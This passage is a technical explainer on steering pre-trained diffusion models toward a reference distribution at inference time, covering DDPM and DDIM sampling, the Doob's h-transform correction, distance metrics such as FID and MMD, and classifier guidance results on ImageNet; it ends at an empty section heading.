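# Steering a pre-trained diffusion model toward a reference distribution at inference time: methods and limits

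## How diffusion models sample, and what a reference distribution is

A diffusion model generates a sample, most often an image, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. A neural network supplies the direction of each step. After training, the model draws its samples from one fixed probability distribution, the base distribution p. Many users want samples from a different distribution q, called the target or reference distribution, but find retraining the network too expensive. Guidance changes the denoising steps to move samples toward q without changing the network's weights.

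A hospital might have 100 chest X-rays from its own machine and want many more like them to test diagnostic software. A model trained on X-rays from many hospitals produces plausible images, but their contrast, framing and mix of diagnoses don't match this hospital's.

### From image to noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most later work builds, known as DDPM. It adds Gaussian noise to a clean image x_0 in T small steps, with variance β_t at step t. One formula gives the noisy image x_t at any level directly:

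$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s\le t}(1-\beta_s).$$

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. The factor in front of x_0 then falls from almost 1 to below 0.01, so x_T is almost pure noise. Training repeatedly draws a clean image, a noise level and some noise, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of ε_θ(x_t, t), its estimate of the noise.

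That guess contains more than it seems to. Write p_t for the distribution of x_t when x_0 comes from p. The score is the gradient ∇ log p_t(x_t), the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. The density itself is out of reach, because its normalising constant is an integral over all possible images, but the constant vanishes when one takes the gradient of the logarithm. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that the ideal noise prediction is the score up to a factor:

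$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\,\frac{\mathbb E[\epsilon \mid x_t]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Tweedie's formula turns the same quantity into an estimate of the clean image. With DDPM's scaling it reads

$$\hat x_0 = \mathbb E[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Many guidance methods act on the predicted clean image, which is an average over all the clean images that could have led to x_t. This average need not resemble any of them. Suppose p puts half its mass at −1 and half at +1. At x_t = 0, the predicted clean value is 0, which p never produces. Similarly, for real images at high noise levels, the prediction is a blur of many candidates.

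### Two ways back

To sample, one starts from pure noise and runs the process in reverse. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treated the noise level as continuous and found that the score is the only unknown in the reversal. For DDPM's noising process there are two reverse equations, with B for Brownian motion and time running from T down to 0, so that dt is negative:

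$$\text{random:}\quad dx = \left[-\tfrac12\beta_t x - \beta_t\nabla\log p_t(x)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,d\bar B$$

$$\text{deterministic:}\quad dx = \left[-\tfrac12\beta_t x - \tfrac12\beta_t\nabla\log p_t(x)\right]dt$$

The random version is a stochastic differential equation (SDE). It adds fresh noise throughout sampling, and its score term is twice as large as in the deterministic version to compensate. The deterministic version is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), in which the starting noise completely determines the final image.

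DDPM's own sampling loop is a step-by-step approximation of the random equation. The standard approximation of the deterministic one is DDIM, from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. One DDIM step is easy to read:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

At each step, the DDIM sampler predicts the clean image, then adds noise back at the next lower level. It reuses the noise it predicted, whereas DDPM replaces some of it with new random noise. DDIM needs no new training and works with far fewer steps. Song, Meng and Ermon report producing good images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM, which took about 20 hours to make 50,000 tiny images on one graphics card.

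With an exact score and infinitely fine steps, both equations give x_t the same distribution p_t at every noise level, including the last. Real samplers only approximate this, so their results differ. Sohl-Dickstein and co-authors ran 1,000 steps of each sampler on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and compared them by FID, a distance defined below for which lower is better. For one noising process, the random sampler scored 4.98 and the deterministic one 15.41; for DDPM's process, the scores were 3.24 and 3.59. So p is best understood as the distribution that the frozen network and its sampler produce together, which is close to the training data's distribution but not identical to it. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) also proves that adding the same guidance term to both samplers can make them produce different distributions.

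Latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, runs this process on compressed codes, so guidance can act on codes instead of pixels. The codes come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. Flow matching trains a network to output the velocity of an ODE that transforms noise into data. Curvo, Zhdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Mean* that, for the usual straight-line path, this velocity is the predicted clean sample minus the current sample, divided by the time remaining.

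### Four kinds of target

The hospital could describe what it wants with a label or a prompt c, such as "chest X-ray, pneumonia". The target is then the conditional distribution, which Bayes' rule ties to the base:

$$q(x) = p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x).$$

This works as far as the model's vocabulary reaches. No prompt names the look of one particular machine.

A reward is a function r(x) that scores an image, for instance a network trained on radiologists' ratings of legibility. Maximising r outright would lead to freakish images with high scores, so the usual target is a tilted distribution. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, write it as

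$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\alpha\big),$$

which is the distribution with the best trade between average reward and closeness to p, where α is the price of departing from p. A label is the special case r(x) = log p(c | x) with α = 1. For a general reward nothing dictates α, so the user has to choose how far to tilt, and two users with the same reward may have different targets.

The 100 X-rays are a third kind of specification, a reference set. *MMD Guidance* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this example, with 50 to 100 images. Here q has no formula, and the examples are a method's only information about it. They determine some features of q much more precisely than others. The machine's contrast is visible in every image. But if 30 of the 100 patients have pneumonia, the standard error on that share is about 4.6 percentage points, and a finding that occurs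 in one patient in a hundred has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of being missing from the set.

Finally, the hospital might specify proportions, for example that 30 percent of the images show pneumonia and half of them show women. These proportions do not fully determine q, because they do not specify what the images within each group look like. A natural way to define q is to keep the base model's distribution within each group k and change only the group's share from p(k) to π_k, so that q(x) = Σ π_k p(x | k). The density ratio q(x)/p(x), on which the exact guidance term depends, is then π_k/p(k) for every image in group k.

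These specifications obscure the difference between requiring each sample to satisfy a condition and requiring the samples together to follow a distribution, and much of the literature is imprecise about it. We can check the first requirement image by image, but the second concerns the sampler, so no single image can meet or fail it. For example, a sampler that returned the same flawless pneumonia X-ray a thousand times would satisfy the prompt every time, but its output would be far from p(x | c), which includes mild and severe cases in old and young patients.

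A toy experiment by Curvo and colleagues shows that a reference set can steer a diffusion model without making its samples match the reference distribution. They guided a model of two-dimensional data, which form two crescents, using reference sets with 15 or 85 percent of their points in one crescent. Changing the share moved the samples from one crescent to the other, but the samples converged on the majority crescent instead of reproducing the 15-to-85 split.

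Even if a model samples perfectly from a q with 30 percent pneumonia images, a hundred independent draws will contain 30 such images give or take four or five. Getting exactly 30 in every hundred requires coordination between samples, which is a stronger requirement than sampling from q.

### Notation, and the trouble with guidance scales

From here on, x_0 is a clean sample, x_t is a noisy one, and t = 0 means clean data. Curvo and colleagues instead run time from noise at 0 to data at 1, and the DDIM paper writes α_t for DDPM's ᾱ_t. Many papers also use q for the noising process, but here it always means the target. A hat, as in q̂, marks the distribution that a guided sampler actually produces.

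The guidance scale w multiplies the guidance term. For a label, w = 1 means plain conditional sampling, w = 0 ignores the label, and w above 1 exaggerates it. Published values are not comparable until one has checked the definition:

| Convention | Symbol | Plain conditional sampling | Stronger guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, and here | w | w = 1 | larger w |
| Bradley and Nakkiran | γ | γ = 1 | larger γ |
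| Papers that count only the excess over plain conditioning | w | w = 0 | larger w |
| Uehara and colleagues, with r = log p(c given x) | α | α = 1 | smaller α |

A "scale of 3" in the third row is a scale of 4 in the first.

### Measuring the distance to the target

Suppose the hospital's true pneumonia rate is 30 percent, but only 5 percent of a guided sampler's images show pneumonia, and every image is otherwise perfect. This error affects the common measures very differently.

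The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages a log density ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat q) = \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\log q(x) - \log \hat q(x)\right].$$

In the example, KL(q‖q̂) is about 0.32. It would be infinite if the sampler dropped pneumonia entirely, which is why Lai and colleagues describe minimising it as mode-covering. KL is not symmetric, and dropping pneumonia raises KL(q̂‖q) to only log(1/0.7), about 0.36, so a method that minimises this version can be mode-seeking and lose a minority group. KL is also infinite for any two distributions that do not overlap, however close together they are. Computing it requires densities, and Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues note that estimating it reliably from samples takes a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

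The Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to move probability mass until q̂ becomes q, where effort is mass times distance. It stays informative even when the distributions do not overlap. In the example, a quarter of the mass has to move from healthy to pneumonia, and the effort depends on how distance between images is measured. In pixel distance, a faint shadow on a lung may matter less than the patient standing two centimetres to the left. A group with 1 percent of the mass can never contribute much to the total. Estimation is again the practical obstacle, because the error shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions. Halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many samples.

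Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces densities with a similarity function k(x, y), the kernel, and compares average similarities within and between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\hat q, q) = \mathbb E[k(x,x')] + \mathbb E[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)], \qquad x,x'\sim\hat q,\;\; y,y'\sim q.$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only if the distributions are equal. Its estimation error does not grow with dimension as the Wasserstein distance's does, which makes it attractive when there are only 100 X-rays. Its gradient can also serve as guidance. However, the MMD works poorly if the kernel's width is badly chosen. If the kernel is too wide, almost any two images count as similar and the MMD detects only large differences between the distributions. If it is too narrow, no two images count as similar.

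Published comparisons mostly rely on scores computed from features, the internal activations of a separate image-recognition network. The Fréchet distance (FD) fits a Gaussian to each set of features and compares means μ and covariances Σ:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

FID is the same formula with features from the Inception network. It is zero whenever the features of two image sets have the same mean and covariance, even if the sets differ in other ways, and it doesn't reflect anything the features omit, such as a subtle lesion. With 100 images, the covariance estimate for Inception's 2,048 features is badly degenerate. FID also depends on the comparison set. The same model from Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against test images. Values computed with different feature networks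 aren't comparable either. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues use the DINOv2 network, and their FD values for face photographs lie between 574 and 1,221.

Kernel distance (KD) is squared MMD on such features, usually with a cubic polynomial kernel. It works better than FD on small samples, but the cubic kernel compares moments only up to the third order, so two different distributions can have a KD of zero.

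A single distance combines two faults, poor images and missing ones, which precision and recall measure separately. For precision, a ball in feature space is centred on each real image and just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. A real outlier has a huge ball, which can inflate precision. Density addresses this by counting how many real balls contain each generated image and dividing by k. It can therefore exceed 1, and it is higher when samples crowd into the densest region of the real data. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

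All four measure proportions poorly. A thousand images with 5 percent pneumonia contain 50 such cases, which may be enough for at least one to land in the ball around each of the hospital's 30. Recall and coverage could then both be close to 1 even though the pneumonia rate is wrong by a factor of six.

A sampler can score well on nearly everything on this list by copying. If it returned the hospital's own 100 X-rays, it would have an FD of zero and full precision, recall and coverage against those same images. Evaluating on X-rays that the guidance never used guards against this, but with only 100 available, each one held back for testing leaves one fewer for guidance.

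## The correction that would reach a target distribution exactly

A guided sampler needs the target's score at every noise level, but the frozen network supplies only the base distribution's. The difference between the two has an exact formula. Let ρ(x_0) = q(x_0)/p(x_0) be the density ratio, and suppose q puts no mass where p has none. Add noise to the target exactly as to the base, and write k_t(x | x_0) for the density of reaching x from the clean sample x_0. The noisy target is then

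$$q_t(x)=\int k_t(x\mid x_0)\,p(x_0)\,\rho(x_0)\,dx_0 = p_t(x)\,h_t(x), \qquad h_t(x)=\mathbb E_p[\rho(x_0)\mid x_t=x].$$

The second equality is Bayes' rule, since k_t(x | x_0) p(x_0) equals p_t(x) times the posterior p(x_0 | x_t = x). So h_t(x) is the density ratio averaged over all the clean samples that x could still become, each weighted by its probability under the base model. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

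$$\nabla\log q_t(x)=\nabla\log p_t(x)+\nabla\log h_t(x).$$

Suppose 10 percent of the base model's X-rays show pneumonia and the hospital wants 30 percent. The density ratio ρ is then 3 for pneumonia images and 0.78 for the rest. If a noisy image is equally likely to become either, its average ratio is h = 1.89. The correction points in the direction that increases h fastest. Scaling ρ doesn't change the correction, so ρ only has to be known up to a constant factor.

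This construction, known as Doob's h-transform, replaces the base score in either reverse equation with the sum above. With the exact correction, the random and deterministic samplers both follow q_t at every noise level, so the discrepancy that Bradley and Nakkiran proved between them can arise only from inexact guidance.

To reach q exactly, the sampler must also start from q_T, the fully noised target. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) derives the guided process and shows that it runs from q_T to q. Practical samplers start from the base model's noise instead, which *D-DOIT* (2026) notes is exact only if the tilt leaves the distribution at the last noise level unchanged.

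### Labels, rewards and the KL penalty

For a label c, the density ratio is p(c | x_0)/p(c), and averaging it over the clean completions gives h_t(x) = p(c | x_t = x)/p(c). The exact correction is therefore ∇ log p(c | x_t), the gradient of the log-probability that the noisy image will end up with the label. For a reward, ρ is proportional to exp(r(x_0)/α), and h_t is the average of that exponential over the clean completions. Uehara and colleagues call α log h_t the soft value function, which predicts the final reward from a noisy state.

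The tilted distribution makes the best trade between average reward and closeness to the base, measured by KL divergence, and the proof takes one line. For any distribution π, with Z the constant that normalises q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α)/Z, writing out the KL terms gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\alpha\log Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

Only the last term depends on π, and its minimum is zero, reached when π = q. For example, suppose the base produces two kinds of image equally often, with reward 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and α = 0.455. A 90-to-10 split has an average reward of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0.368 from the base, so it scores 0.733. A 99-to-1 split has a higher average reward but scores only 0.700 because its divergence is 0.637.

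Optimal control leads to the same correction. In *Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Pandey, Sofian and colleagues (2025) penalize both the final image and the squared size of every push along the way. If the push is added to the score, the one that minimizes the total penalty is proportional to the gradient of log E[exp(−c) | x_t], where c is the penalty on the final image. This gradient equals ∇ log h_t when c = −r/α. In this sense, the exact correction is also the smallest one that reaches the target distribution.

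### A two-mode example

Take a one-dimensional base distribution, an equal mixture of N(−2, 0.25) and N(2, 0.25), and a target with the same two components in proportions 0.9 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, add noise of standard deviation σ without shrinking the data. (A DDPM noise level corresponds to σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t.) The noise widens both components to variance 0.25 + σ² and leaves their weights alone. Under the base, the posterior probability that a noisy point x came from the left mode is

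$$\ell(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(4x/(0.25+\sigma^2)\big)}.$$

The density ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the left component and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the right one, so

$$h_t(x)=1.8\,\ell+0.2\,(1-\ell),\qquad \nabla\log h_t(x)=-\frac{6.4}{0.25+\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\ell(1-\ell)}{h_t(x)}.$$

Here are the values at x = 2, the centre of the mode that the target wants less of:

| σ | Left-mode share ℓ | h | Correction |
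|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 | −0.016 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.87 | −0.071 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.20 | −0.042 |
| 0.5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.20 | −7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.20 | −2 × 10⁻¹² |

At σ = 2 the correction is more than three times as large as the base score of −0.12. For noise added in this way, Tweedie's formula makes the score the predicted clean value minus x, divided by σ², as *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows. The correction is therefore the prediction of a model of the target minus that of the base model, divided by σ². From this point the base model predicts 1.50 and a model of the target would predict −0.18, so the correction is (−0.18 − 1.50)/4 = −0.42. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, give the matching identity for images under a constraint, in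 which the correction points from the average of all completions toward the average of those that satisfy the constraint.

The correction is small at both ends of the table. At high noise, nearly every point could still end up in either mode, so h is almost flat. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that the variance of h can only fall as noise increases. They trained a network to estimate h for CIFAR-10 images, with "contains enough red pixels" as the constraint, and the variance of its estimates fell from 0.15 on clean images to 0.0003 at step 900 of 1,000. At low noise, a point at x = 2 will end up in the right mode even if it is moved slightly. The correction is still large between the modes (−6.4 at x = 0 when σ = 0), but only about two base samples in ten thousand lie within 0.25 of the midpoint.

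Proportions are therefore settled early in sampling, while the noise is still about as large as the distance between the modes. A sampler that ran unguided down to σ = 0.5 and then switched on the exact correction would still put about half its samples in each mode. Physicists call the point at which a sample commits to a mode speciation. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, derives this point for two equal point clusters at ±m, where the noisy density has a single peak until σ falls below m and then splits in two. In the example, the split comes at σ = 1.94. Classes of images can differ in thousands of pixels, so they are much further apart than two points on a line and separate at higher noise, earlier in the run.

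In the same example, a sampler that starts from the wrong distribution misses the target even with the exact correction. If it starts at σ = 10 from the noisy base instead of the noisy target and uses the random equation, 89.4 percent of its samples land on the left instead of 90. DDPM's last noise level corresponds to σ above 100, where the shortfall is less than 0.01 percentage points.

Both the size and the direction of the correction matter. At σ = 2, the correction at x = 2 is almost four times as strong as at x = −2, because the formula divides by h, and h is smaller where the target has less mass. Some guidance methods lose this information by rescaling every correction to the same size. When Jaiswal and Farooque equalised the corrections across CIFAR-10 samples while keeping the average size fixed, the share of samples satisfying the constraint fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points.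 They used guidance scales above 1, so the result is better evidence about how well samples satisfy constraints than about whether they follow the target distribution.

### Why h is hard to obtain

In the example, h has a formula because the base is a mixture of two Gaussians. For an image model, h_t(x) is an average over every clean image that the noisy state x might become. One can estimate this average by running the random sampler from x to the end many times, but one must repeat this at every step of every guided sample. Kawata, Oko and colleagues (2025) did this in *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models*, with 30,000 samples for the average at each of 50 denoising steps. The error falls only as one over the square root of the number of samples, and the running time grows with the square of the number of steps.

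Rare completions make the correction even harder to estimate. At x = 2 and σ = 1, only one completion in 600 ends in the left mode, but those completions produce the whole correction. An estimate from a few dozen draws would usually be zero.

Practical methods often approximate the correction by differentiating the rewards of a few completions. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, analysed this shortcut on nearly the same two-mode problem, with a reward that penalises one side of zero by a constant. The exact correction would produce any split the reward implies, including 90 to 10. The shortcut leaves the split at 50 to 50 for any finite number of completions, because the reward is flat on each side and its gradient there is zero. Weighting the completions by their density ratios and comparing averages, as in the difference of predictions above, avoids this failure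 because it does not differentiate the reward, but it needs enough completions to reach both modes. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) presents DOIT, a method that uses this sampling approach to estimate the correction during generation, with no extra network.

Other methods replace the average with the reward of a single point, the predicted clean image. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) gives a closed form for linear rewards but proves that, under standard computational assumptions, some quadratic rewards have no efficient sampler, so no approximation can be both fast and accurate for every reward.

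### Doob's matching

Instead of averaging at sampling time, one can train a network to estimate h beforehand. Each training example adds noise to a clean sample x_0 from the base distribution to get x_t, and the network learns to predict ρ(x_0) from x_t. The prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of ρ(x_0) given x_t, which is h_t. Training does not run the diffusion model, because a formula gives x_t directly from x_0 and random noise.

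But the sampler uses the gradient of log h, and a network can be accurate about h while being badly wrong about its gradient. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the function sin(nx)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows while its slope keeps swinging between −1 and 1. Their remedy, Doob's matching, adds a penalty on the gradient:

$$\min_h\;\mathbb E\big[(h(x_t)-\rho(x_0))^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla h(x_t)\|^2\big].$$

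The base network stays frozen, and each sampling step adds the gradient of the logarithm of the learned h to the network's score. Chang and colleagues prove that, if λ shrinks at the right rate, the squared error of the guidance falls roughly as n^(−2/(d+8)) for n training samples in d dimensions. They use this result to bound the error of the final samples in Wasserstein distance, including errors from the base score, the starting noise and the finite number of steps.

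The guarantee requires roughly ε^(−3(d+8)) training samples to bring the squared Wasserstein-2 distance (which counts squared distances moved) down to about ε, where d is the data dimension. In two dimensions, halving ε takes about a billion times as many samples. If the data lie in a linear subspace, its dimension replaces d in the exponent. This can greatly reduce the number required, but it is a strong assumption for images. The bound gives a sufficient number of samples, and far fewer can be enough in practice. Chang and colleagues used 80,000 samples for their two-dimensional experiments and a guidance network with three hidden layers of 128 units.

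In those experiments, the base distribution was a grid of nine Gaussians or a ring of eight, and the target was the base tilted by a quadratic reward. Doob's matching reduced the Wasserstein-1 distance to the target from 2.417 to 0.247 on the grid and from 3.436 to 0.222 on the ring. The next-best method, which reweights many candidate samples, reached 0.303 on the grid and 0.602 on the ring. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning achieved the highest reward on the grid, but its distance of 2.893 was worse than the unmodified base model's.

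The theory assumes that the density ratio is known and lies between two positive constants. With a reference set such as the hospital's 100 X-rays, one must first estimate the ratio, and the theory's guarantees do not account for errors in that estimate. The theory also excludes conditioning on a hard label, because the ratio is zero for every image without that label. Chang and colleagues nevertheless steered a model of handwritten digits to produce only nines. Almost all the samples are well-formed nines, but the paper does not measure whether their variety matches the target distribution.

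Jaiswal and Farooque work with hard constraints directly by training a small network on clean images with yes-or-no labels. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method raised the share of samples meeting a constraint from 7.2 to 60.0 percent. Each new constraint needs its own network, and each sampling step needs a forward and a backward pass through that network.

Suchkov (2026), in *WEIRDO*, objects to the gradient penalty because the true h is not flat, so penalising its gradient biases the estimate, and λ has to balance that bias against instability. Suchkov instead penalises violations of a differential equation that the true h satisfies. This penalty is zero for the true h, and when the density ratio is bounded away from zero, the squared guidance error falls roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)). In two dimensions, halving the squared error takes 4 times as many samples, compared with 32 times for Doob's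 matching. In 100 dimensions, both bounds require more than 10^15 times as many.

Suchkov also tested the new estimator on a CIFAR-10 model, tilting it toward animals. At a guidance scale of 1, the only scale that targets the tilted distribution, it achieved 11.7 percent of the reward increase expected from the exact tilt, partly because it guided sampling only within a window of noise levels. At a scale of 20, the share of animals rose from 65.3 to 83.1 percent, close to the 85.4 percent from importance resampling, which required 32 times as much computation. But multiplying the correction by 20 changes the target, and the theory does not describe the resulting distribution.

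## Classifier guidance

The exact correction for a label y, ∇ log p(y | x_t), requires only the probability of the label given a noisy image. An ordinary classifier can be trained to estimate this probability, so labels are the easiest target to guide toward. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) turned this into a practical method in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Their classifier differs from a standard one only in taking a noisy image and its noise level as input.

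### From a classifier to a guided step

To train the classifier, one adds noise at a randomly chosen level to a labelled image and adjusts the network to predict the label from the noisy image. Dhariwal and Nichol did this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a network built like the first half of the diffusion model.

At each step, the unguided DDPM sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian N(μ, Σ). Conditioning on y means multiplying this Gaussian by p(y | x) and renormalising, but one can't sample directly from the product. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore approximate log p(y | x) near μ by a straight line with slope g, the classifier's gradient at μ. In one dimension, the log-density of the product is then, up to a constant,

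$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\Sigma}+(x-\mu)\,g \;=\; -\frac{(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^2}{2\Sigma}+\frac{\Sigma g^2}{2},$$

which is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by Σg. A guided step computes μ, Σ and g, then draws from N(μ + wΣg, Σ), where w is the guidance scale. The approximation improves as the steps get finer, because the line only has to fit over a shorter distance. For DDIM, one subtracts w√(1 − ᾱ_t) ∇ log p(y | x_t) from the predicted noise, which adds w times the classifier's gradient to the score.

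If w = 1, the score and classifier are exact, and the steps are infinitely fine, the samples follow p(x | y), apart from a tiny error from starting at pure noise.

### When the classifier becomes a surrogate

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, warn that classifier guidance may lose modes because it maximises the classifier's probability. On this view, the class probability is a surrogate objective: the method optimises it in place of the distance to the target. Whether that is right depends on w. By the identity that gave the tilted distribution, the power target p(x) p(y | x)^w, once normalised, is the distribution π that maximises

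$$\mathbb E_\pi[\log p(y\mid x)]-\frac1w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

At w = 1 this expression equals log p(y) − KL(π ‖ p(· | y)), so maximising it is exactly equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between π and the conditional distribution. When w is greater than 1, the classifier term has more weight than Bayes' rule gives it, and the optimum moves away from p(x | y).

Suppose mild and severe pneumonia are equally common among a base model's X-rays, and an exact classifier gives the label "pneumonia" a probability of 0.5 for mild cases and 0.99 for severe ones. All the images in the target distribution still show pneumonia, but mild cases make up 34 percent of them at w = 1, 20 percent at w = 2, and about 0.1 percent at w = 10.

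The sampler doesn't reach even this power target exactly. The exact correction would be the gradient of log E[p(y | x_0)^w | x_t], which raises the classifier probability to the power w before averaging over clean completions. The scaled classifier gradient is instead the gradient of log (E[p(y | x_0) | x_t])^w, which averages first. The two agree when w = 1 or the image is clean, but generally differ otherwise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a stronger result, that scales other than 1 generally correspond to no valid density. That seems too strong for a single noise level, where p_t(x) p_t(y | x)^w never exceeds p_t(x) and so can always be normalised. The problem is that the densities at different noise levels are not noised versions of one clean distribution.

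### The ImageNet results

Dhariwal and Nichol also guided a second network that already takes the label as input. Its base is p(x | y), so a classifier scale of s on top of it amounts to w = 1 + s. Their results for 256 × 256 images were:

| Diffusion network | Classifier scale | w | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label input | none | 0 | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without label input | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
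| Without label input | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With label input | none | 1 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With label input | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With label input | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Guidance in the second row should have been exact, but its FID is worse than with no guidance. If the labels come up in the base model's own proportions, exact samples from p(x | y) pooled over all labels follow p(x), and the FID stays at 26.21. The increase therefore probably reflects errors in the classifier's gradient. The images are further evidence of such errors. The classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50 percent, but Dhariwal and Nichol saw no convincing members of that class. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100 percent and the images looked right, while recall fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

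In 2021, the FID of 4.59 beat the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, then the leading generative adversarial network (a generator trained to fool a second network). Recall was also higher, at 0.52 against 0.28 for BigGAN-deep. Later models have reached FIDs well below both. Samples are closer to real photographs at w = 2 than at w = 1, even though w = 1 has the correct target. This is probably because the base network produces many malformed images, and removing them by sharpening the condition helps more than the lost variety hurts. By w = 11, the loss of variety outweighs this benefit.

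FID may also be unreliable here. Kawar and colleagues cite a suggestion that repeated steps along a classifier's gradient resemble an adversarial attack on the Inception network, whose features FID uses. If so, guidance could improve the score without improving the images.

### Accurate classifiers with bad gradients

Classifiers are trained to predict correct probabilities, but guidance uses the gradients of those probabilities. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) show that the gradients can be inaccurate even when the probabilities are nearly correct. They took a 50-dimensional Gaussian with a known label probability and multiplied that probability by 1 + sin(nx_1)/n, where x_1 is the first coordinate. This adds a ripple like the one in Chang and colleagues' example for h. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the classifier's KL divergence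 from the true label probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of its gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a ripple of height 1/√n, the KL divergence fell tenfold while the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300.

In theory, smoothness removes the problem. Sahu and colleagues prove that if the classifier is about as smooth as the true label probabilities, a KL divergence of ε² keeps the squared gradient error below roughly dε in d dimensions. They also prove that the dependence on ε cannot be improved, so halving this error bound requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter. They note that typical deep networks may not satisfy one of the smoothness conditions.

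The test on handwritten digits is closer to practice. It compared two classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, which were smooth in one and had kinks in the other. They reached accuracies of 86.7 and 86.1 percent, with almost the same cross-entropy (the usual training loss). An independent classifier recognised the intended digit in more of the images guided by the smooth classifier. This is evidence that the smooth classifier was better at steering images toward the intended label, but it does not show whether the images matched the variety of real digits.

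A gradient can raise the class score without improving the image. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values. If the log-odds of a class have a slope of 0.01 in each value, changing every value by 1/255 in the favourable direction raises the log-odds by 7.7. This turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into better than 2 to 1, yet nobody would notice the change to the image. Kawar and colleagues saw this happen when they changed images to maximise a standard classifier's probability for a target class and got changes that looked like noise.

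In a guided sampler, the diffusion model's own score counteracts such changes by pulling the sample back toward plausible images. This may be why Dhariwal and Nichol could raise the scale tenfold without, by their account, producing adversarial examples. This pull doesn't help when the classifier's gradient carries no information. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) used a classifier trained only on clean images of four kinds of ball. Its gradients at successive steps were almost perpendicular to each other, as random directions would be.

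Kawar and colleagues address this problem with adversarial training. They add noise to a training image, alter it further until the classifier gets it wrong, and then train the classifier to label the altered image correctly. On a label-conditioned ImageNet model at 128 × 128 pixels, replacing a standard classifier with this one raised precision from 0.78 to 0.82 and improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85. Human raters also preferred the new images. Recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56, so the quality of individual images improved but coverage of the class declined slightly.

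### A classifier for the density ratio

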